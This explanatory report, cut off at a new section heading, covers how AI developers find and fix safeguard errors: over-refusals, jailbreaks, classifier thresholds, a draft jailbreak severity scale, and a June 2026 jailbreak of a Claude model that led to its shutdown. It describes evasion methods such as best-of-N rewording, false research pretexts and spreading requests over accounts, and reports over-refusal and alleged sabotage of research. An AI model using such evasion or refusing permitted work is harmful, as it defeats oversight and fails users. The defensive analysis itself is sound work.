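# Using User Feedback and Reported Failures to Improve AI Safeguards

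## Safeguards and their two kinds of error

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to stop the models from giving harmful help. These include training the model itself, screening requests and answers with a separate program, restricting who gets access, and monitoring use afterwards. Because a stranger's purpose is hard to judge from a little text, every safeguard blocks some legitimate requests and lets some harmful ones through. Developers learn of many of these mistakes from users who complain about refused questions, researchers who report tricks that defeat the filters, and customers who describe unexpected behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks blocked users to report such mistakes and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

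This work matters because safeguards can be the only difference between a public product and a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model with two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos. Anthropic's rival OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

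### The layers a request passes through

OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of safeguards and don't rely on any single one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers around it, and offline detection after the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same layers, plus action against accounts, which OpenAI also takes.

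In one invented request, a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is toxic for an adult who may have taken an overdose. In another, someone who means to poison people asks for help producing a toxin and says it is for a graduate research project. Both requests involve dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate and harmful uses and is common in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

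The innermost layer is the model's own training, in which the developer teaches it to decline dangerous requests and answer the rest. The nurse may run into over-refusal, where the model treats the words "toxic dose" as a sign of bad intent and declines a question it should answer. The poisoner hopes to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard. The research story may be enough, or the poisoner may need many rounds of rewording. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful tasks.

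Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that score a model's requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They can block an answer before it starts or partway through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes two stages. A fast classifier checks only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If this classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the text on the user's screen pauses until a second check clears it or confirms the harm.

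The nurse's question would probably trigger the first stage and should pass the second. On Anthropic's Fable 5, the outcome would have depended on when the nurse asked. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. An August update lets far more clinical questions through but still blocks toxicology, and a question about a toxic dose belongs to both categories. If the classifier flags the question, a less capable model answers instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic also checks files, web search results and stored memory, so an attached poisoning protocol could trigger the block even if nothing the nurse typed did.

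The poisoner now has to fool the classifier as well as the model. OpenAI trains the two separately, so that a disguise that works on one will not necessarily work on the other.

Blocks can also lead a provider to treat the whole account more strictly. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic describes raising the sensitivity of its filters for users who repeatedly break its rules and lowering it again after a quiet period. OpenAI has trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers risky. Warnings and bans are more severe measures. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and banned users can appeal, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Account-level measures could compound earlier mistakes for a nurse at a poison centre who asks about overdoses all day, because repeated wrongful flags bring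 on stricter filters, which produce more flags. The poisoner can open another account or spread the work over several. OpenAI expects this kind of evasion in its analysis of cyberattacks, with users combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

The last layer is a later review of stored traffic, which can catch misuse that shows only in aggregate. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns across an account. This review comes too late to withhold an answer, but the developer can still close the account and find the gap in its earlier safeguards. The review also requires stored traffic, and some business customers don't let the developer keep any. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a tool for these customers,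 which flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a safeguard and that 100 of them are harmful. With invented counts, the result might look like this:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| Legitimate (900) | 45 (false positives) | 855 |

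A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard refuses or blocks. It is called over-refusal when the model itself refuses. A false negative is a harmful request or answer that a safeguard lets through. Suppose a safeguard receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the legitimate ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks, is 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is 80 of 125, or 64 percent. In real traffic, harmful requests are much rarer than one in ten, which lowers precision even when the other two rates stay the same.

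A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. Suppose lowering the threshold catches 90 of 100 harmful requests instead of 80, but blocks 90 of 900 legitimate ones instead of 45. Recall rises to 90 percent, the false-positive rate doubles to 10 percent, and half of all blocked requests are now legitimate. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones. Besides doubtful requests, Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests it considers probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin.

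Adding layers has a similar effect, because a request must pass every layer to get through. Two independent layers with the rates in the table would miss 4 percent of harmful requests but block almost 10 percent of legitimate ones. Real layers make some of the same errors, so both changes are smaller in practice.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, measured both kinds of error for Astra with safeguards switched on, and OpenAI published the results. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. It also blocked 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. In OpenAI's own biology test of the model without its classifiers, the score for safe answers to the most severe prompts also rose, from 94.3 to 99.8 percent,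 while refusals of benign prompts doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra improved on both errors, handling harmful requests more safely and refusing fewer requests needlessly. The findings are compatible because they come from different sets of prompts, but an average over many subjects can hide a trade-off within one of them. None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use, because the test sets rely heavily on hard cases, including prompts from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

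People can also disagree about which cell of the table a case belongs in. In explaining how it tunes its biology classifier, Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside the categories it is meant to cover. Those categories include toxicology, so blocking a toxicologist's honest question about toxins counts as correct, even though the request is legitimate and the user loses the answer. A developer can therefore report a low false-positive rate while turning away most of a profession.

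### How each error comes to light

A nurse whose legitimate question is blocked knows it immediately. On Fable, the user sees a notice, the name of the model that wrote the answer, and a "Send feedback" option for objecting. A poisoner who gets a useful answer has good reason not to report it. Complaints therefore reveal wrongful blocks but almost never harmful answers, so a company that tuned its safeguards by complaints alone would keep loosening them.

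False negatives give users no refusal to complain about, so evidence of them has to come from people who look for them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards in June 2026, so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Hired testers and reviewers of stored traffic find other gaps, some of which go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covers one that lasted 11 months, which Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report.

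Users normally know at once when they have been blocked, but there has been one notable exception. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to degrade its answers to people who seemed to be developing frontier language models, without telling them. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, described the outcry that followed and the company's switch to visible blocks a day after the launch. In its apology, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". Its reasons for hiding the safeguard had some substance, though. A notice that lets a nurse complain about a block also helps a poisoner work out which wording to try next, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can aim more narrowly and produce very few false positives.

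### From single words to whole subjects

Complaints about needless refusals go back to the early chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with people's judgements of their answers, says the discussion peaked in 2023, around the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. Models of that period declined harmless questions because of individual words. A common check was to ask how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reproduces one such refusal, in which a model with ordinary instruction training was asked how to kill a Python process and answered that it could not assist with illegal or harmful activities. The textbook attributes such refusals partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and notes that the refusals have since become less prominent.

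In 2026 the complaint returned, this time because of a classifier. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reported that Fable 5 was blocking innocuous prompts, including a greeting. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the conversation was switched to a weaker model, though the question soon went through normally. In biology, the classifier was stepping in by design. Dianne Na Penn, who heads product management for research and labs at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company had recognised that some benign requests would be blocked at first. Design hardly explains a blocked "hello", however, and a spokesperson conceded to The Register that the safeguards had been too stringent. Repairing such a failure requires knowing which layer caused it, since retraining the model does not fix a classifier that fires too easily.

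### From a report to a repair

Suppose the nurse presses "Send feedback". The company first has to collect the report with enough of the conversation to see what happened. Staff then triage it, deciding whether it deserves attention ahead of thousands of other complaints and any new jailbreak. If it does, they turn it into a test made up of clinical questions the system should answer and similar but dangerous ones it should still block. The test measures both kinds of error, so the company can set the threshold by deciding how many nurses it will turn away to stop one more poisoner. It then retrains whichever layer was at fault, the classifier or the model. Finally, it checks that the nurse's question now gets an answer and that the system hasn't started to let harmful content through.

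Fixing one kind of error tends to create the other, so the work then starts over. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which gives the affected programmers new errors to report.

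## Collecting reports of jailbreaks, odd behaviour and wrongful refusals

When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a harmless debugging request, the programmer can press a feedback button, write to support, complain on a public forum or switch to another model. Companies hear about only some of these cases, so they also count blocks and study stored conversations. Each channel reaches different people, and few channels capture both wrongful blocks and harmful answers.

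### Buttons, forms and appeals

A thumbs-down is the quickest report to make, and people who would never write a complaint may click it. But the click doesn't show whether they met a refusal, a factual mistake or a rude tone, so a written form can include a question about this. Anthropic wants Fable users to send feedback when a block seems unrelated to the subjects its classifiers cover, and when legitimate work within those subjects keeps getting blocked. A blocked cake recipe is a classifier error. When a toxicologist is blocked all week, however, the classifier may be working as designed, and the company has to reconsider the rule.

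A report button in the developer's own product can't collect reports from people who use the model through someone else's product. Many apps call Claude through its API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Unless the app's maker has set up fallback, a blocked request returns the status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field with the reason the model stopped. If the app ignores that field, its user may see an empty or cut-off answer and blame the app.

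Email to a support team suits people who need to explain a problem at length. But the email isn't linked to the conversation, so staff have to find the blocked request before they can judge it.

In an appeal, users can explain who they are and what their work is for, which is information no classifier has. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reproduces the notice that appeared when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, blocked a cybersecurity request. The notice linked to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens some safeguards for people with a legitimate defensive purpose. Helton applied and was approved for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later.

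Reporting channels matter more when a provider closes a user's account. OpenAI lets banned users appeal. One customer who paid Google $250 a month for its AI service emailed support, then complained on a public forum that Google had disabled the service without warning and offered no self-service appeal. The dispute apparently concerned unofficial tools, so it isn't evidence of how often Google's Gemini models refuse harmless questions, but it illustrates that users may complain publicly when private channels seem closed.

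### Complaints in public

Programmers often report problems with Claude Code on Anthropic's public issue tracker on GitHub. In April 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users filed more than 30 reports there of usage-policy blocks on seemingly harmless content. Such complaints had been rising steeply since October 2025, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register. Users wrote that Claude refused prompts in Russian, flagged teaching material for a cybersecurity lab and, when they used the API, ignored exemptions that Anthropic had already approved. The ignored exemptions point to a fault in the access rules, which retraining the classifier would not fix.

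To calculate an error rate, Anthropic would need to know how many legitimate requests Claude Code received in a month and how many of them it blocked. Thirty complaints in that month don't provide either number. If use of the tool grew tenfold, complaints could grow tenfold with no change in the classifier. One fault can prompt a dozen people to file the same issue, while thousands of others hit it and file nothing. Some of the reported blocks may have been correct. Still, a jump in complaints right after a release is a good reason to examine what the release changed.

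Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026 set off another wave of complaints. Besides the blocked greeting, The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* lists a refusal to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect" and a plea to allow work on management software for labs that do no research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained on X that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Unlike the greeting, "cancer" probably triggered the deliberate block on biology. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats, so complaints can rise because a developer has deliberately tightened its safeguards.

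Game developers ran into another deliberate rule that autumn. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that they complained the tool refused to help clone games even when a client had commissioned the work. Anthropic then confirmed that it had introduced the limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. The tool was working as intended, and the developers object to the rule itself and its lack of exemptions.

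Public forums also expose odd behaviour that nobody can yet explain. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes how users on X, GitHub and Reddit compared prompts and test results in spring 2026 because Claude seemed to have got worse. Many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose to save computing power. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models intentionally and traced the reports to three separate issues. One was that it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4 because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed that change on April 7 after users objected, and had resolved all three issues by April 20. The users had noticed a real change, though by Anthropic's account they were wrong about its cause.

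The cause can also lie in training. In November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano claimed on X that Claude tries to sabotage machine-learning research, and built an add-on that sends such work to rival models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the reply an Anthropic spokesperson posted the next day. The spokesperson wrote that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training. One example was kernel work, which means writing the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. A user who runs into such a limit gets a poor answer without notice, and because no classifier blocks the request, the failure does not appear in logs of blocked requests.

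Public channels miss some groups of users. A nurse, for example, is unlikely to open a GitHub issue. These channels also suit reports of wrongful refusals much better than reports of jailbreaks, because a poisoner can copy any working jailbreak posted there.

### Bounties, hired testers and outside warnings

A bug bounty encourages outsiders to look for harmful output by paying for flaws that meet its terms. Anthropic ran one on Fable 5's classifiers, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. How much this result means depends on what the terms reward. If a bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks, testers have little incentive to report a trick that unlocks a single task, and the company may never hear of it. In the month the model came out, researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards that was not a universal jailbreak.

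A company can direct contracted red-teamers to test whatever worries it most. The outside organisations that Anthropic hired found no universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round. Another partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some of them using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. A company can easily repeat the same list after every update, but this won't reveal unpublished techniques. Testers who adapt when they are blocked are more likely to find those, though a short contract limits how far they get.

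Anthropic doesn't expect such testing to find everything. It thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That plan depends on both monitoring real traffic and receiving reports.

Customers, other companies and governments sometimes see misuse that the developer has missed. Amazon, for example, both offers Claude through its cloud service and has researchers who test it. Developers also share what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse. Anthropic used these cases to strengthen its own safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it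 thought this appropriate. A rival that receives such a warning can search its own traffic for the same group. This channel suits serious misuse but will rarely reveal wrongful refusals, such as a model declining to answer a nurse's question.

### Counting blocks and summarising conversations

A company can record every block its classifiers make, whether or not users complain. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The figure includes both correct and wrongful blocks, and the average hides large differences between users. For example, a biologist could have hit a fallback in nearly every session while most programmers saw none.

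To separate the two kinds of block, a person or another AI system has to judge a sample of them. Anthropic evidently does something like this, because its billing rules refer to its classifiers' false-positive rates. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges for requests that certain classifiers block before any output. The charge applies to biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, false-positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. The rate for biology may be lower than biologists would expect, since it depends on whether Anthropic counts its deliberate blocks of honest questions as errors.

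Counts of blocks also leave out harmful requests that no classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) can find some of these requests, as well as wrongful flags. It uses Claude models to summarise conversations so that staff can study patterns of use without reading the conversations themselves. A model notes what each conversation is about. The system turns these notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, leaving out private details, and the system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the right category 94 percent of the time, against 5 percent for random guessing. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

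Researchers used Clio to check the safety classifiers that Anthropic ran at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster of similar conversations, the researchers compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low concern scores suggested false positives, while those with few flags but high scores suggested false negatives.

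The classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions about security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the large amount of personal information in résumés set off the rules against tracking people. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Even when the classifiers missed a conversation, the model could still refuse to produce harmful output. Résumés and security questions came up again in the 2026 complaints, after Anthropic had introduced new classifiers, so successive generations of classifiers may struggle with some of the same harmless subjects.

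The researchers treated Sonnet's scores as correct in this comparison, so it would not reveal a mistake that Sonnet shared with the classifiers. Clio also relies on patterns across many conversations, so it can miss a lone poisoner who asks only once. It is better at detecting coordinated abuse. For example, it found a group of accounts that were all generating search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules.

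For safety investigations like that one, Anthropic drops two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final check for private details. A few authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Even with every protection, Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries.

### Thirty days of stored traffic

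Clio did not cover business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept none of their conversations. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for all prompts and answers on Mythos-class models, its most capable group, which includes Fable 5. The company said the data would help it defend against new jailbreaks and attacks that operate across many requests, and identify and reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small rewordings of a request until one gets through. The whole series is easy to recognize as an attack, even though a single rewording may look like an odd question.

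By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags potential harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company has also promised not to train new Claude models on the data. If reviewers mostly open conversations that have been flagged, they are well placed to spot wrongful flags, but they depend on the automated systems to find harm.

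The rule overrode the contracts of companies that had negotiated zero retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Some customers face strict rules on who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports. Others would have had to change contracts and tell their own clients that another company now held the clients' data.

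Anthropic responded in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. It developed the tool with more than 100 customers, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the stored conversations and the encryption keys themselves, while Anthropic's automated systems search the conversations for signs of serious misuse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the system sends each suspected threat to the customer's security team as a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI had announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier. It monitors for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos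 and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Eligible customers can use zero retention for their internal applications until they move to the new system, but the classifiers can still block their requests in real time.

The compromise gives up part of the rule's original purpose. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, nobody at Anthropic can review the conversations, and the company does not use them to train classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but here the reviewers work for the customer. If a hospital's security team recognises a false alarm, Anthropic may learn of it only if the hospital reports it. For customers with the most sensitive data, Anthropic therefore again learns of wrongful blocks mostly through complaints.

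### What a useful report contains

Two complaints about Opus 4.7 on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, differ sharply in how useful they would be to an engineer. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), the user lists steps that reproduce the block, such as asking the model to change a setting from true to false. The user also explains what should have happened, notes that the error becomes more frequent even when the prompt stays the same, and includes a request ID, which can help staff find the exact exchange. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, the steps to reproduce are "use opus 4.7" and the expected behaviour is "oh ffs". However, the angry post gives the editor's exact version number, while the careful one gives only "Latest" and two conflicting model names. A form that fills in technical details automatically would spare users from guessing.

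Cursor's form asks for the ID of a request that the user made with privacy mode off. If nobody has stored the conversation, an ID can't be used to find it, so the report has to contain the whole exchange, including any attached protocol, since a file can trigger a block too. The nurse should also copy the wording of the notice and explain what the answer was for, since a drug name and a dose don't reveal a purpose. Trying the question again in a new conversation also helps. If it goes through, something earlier in the old conversation may have caused the block.

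A jailbreak report needs the full sequence of prompts and answers, the model's name and the number of attempts, including those that failed, because a trick that works once in 200 tries is a different problem from one that works every time. The researcher should also test whether the same wording unlocks other harmful tasks, which would suggest a universal jailbreak, and send the findings privately to the company.

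## Deciding which reports to act on first

AI companies receive jailbreak reports from researchers and complaints from programmers, nurses and toxicologists whose requests were blocked, and they can't fix everything at once. To triage a jailbreak report, staff try to reproduce what the researcher saw, then decide whether the model's answer breaks the company's written policy. They also compare the answer with what an attacker could already get elsewhere and rate how severe the problem is. Most of what companies have published about these steps concerns cybersecurity, where a disputed report led to Anthropic's most powerful models going offline in June 2026.

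### Reproducing the report

Staff run the reported prompts on the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Because a model's answers vary, they may have to do this many times. If a trick works once in 200 tries, ten attempts will all fail about 95 percent of the time, and staff need roughly 600 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work. They also have to check the output, since a model can write attack code that looks convincing but doesn't run.

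Anthropic has automated some of the sorting for its own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation after each answer. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. An attack that Claude refused can usually wait longer for review than one it helped with.

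On Fable 5, this method flagged 94 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But 1 percent of a million harmless conversations is 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers still depend on the priority score to choose what to read. And because the test treated the stronger classifier's labels as correct, the 94 percent figure doesn't account for harm that both systems missed.

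### Deciding whether the safeguard failed

An answer that surprises a researcher may be one the company meant to allow. In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended handling |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems to test them), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
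| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited tasks are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, though defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. A high-risk task can be a crime or legitimate work, depending on who does it and with whose permission.

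These categories determine which reports describe errors. It is a safeguard failure if Fable writes ransomware, and a false positive if it blocks ordinary debugging. If a penetration tester is blocked despite having a client's written permission, the complaint should go to the people who write the policy, as with the toxicologist. Reports about low-risk requests are harder to judge because Anthropic deliberately allows some of these requests and blocks others. Some reports fall outside these categories. Cheating in games and solving captchas are covered by other classifiers or by none, and Anthropic doesn't mind if someone gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, since it publishes those prompts itself.

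Staff sometimes can't categorize a task until they compare Fable with other tools. Finding a software flaw, for example, is high-risk if only Fable can do it and low-risk if other models can too. A task can therefore become low-risk as competitors improve, even if Fable doesn't change.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Together with the policy, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. CJS is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

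Staff score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts. Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks the jailbreak works on, and a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

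The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is high when someone with little prompting skill can turn the technique into a working attack on the first or second try. Discoverability is high when the technique is already public, and 0 when finding it takes months of specialist work or when a trusted reporter has kept it confidential.

Staff add up the four scores to get a level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case they assign CJS-0, even if the technique is public and anyone can use it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the highest level, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

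The calculated level is also a minimum. Staff may raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses. Setting a minimum stops managers from lowering an awkward result, but staff can still choose low scores at the start, and scoring capability gain leaves plenty of room for judgement.

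Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal, and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would rate only CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

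A falling baseline makes sense for setting priorities, since there is little reason to hurry to suppress what any scanner can find. But the baseline includes other companies' models, some of which may have weak safeguards. If three developers release models with the same weakness, each can cite the other two as the baseline and score its own jailbreak at zero.

Scoring reports on discoverability also gives researchers who want a quick fix a reason to post jailbreaks online, because a public jailbreak scores higher than one reported privately. The difference in scores does accurately reflect the immediate danger.

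Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research which found that choosing software flaws to fix by CVSS severity score alone works no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The draft jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

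For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying provisional countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch its main reporting channels, including a new HackerOne programme for Fable 5.

### The Amazon report

Anthropic had no such scale when it released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Thursday, the Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. Fable had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

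Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but the finding also reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it that Thursday on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

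Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. Shortly after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed approval to give access to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

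Anthropic had told officials that day that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results. It later published a test of that argument. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

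The company trained its new classifier anyway, working closely with the government. The technique still gets through in under 1 percent of cases, and Anthropic says the model may then give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

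The repair caused more false positives for programmers doing routine coding, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. The benefit of these extra blocks is also doubtful, because when the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own test.

### Was the shutdown proportionate?

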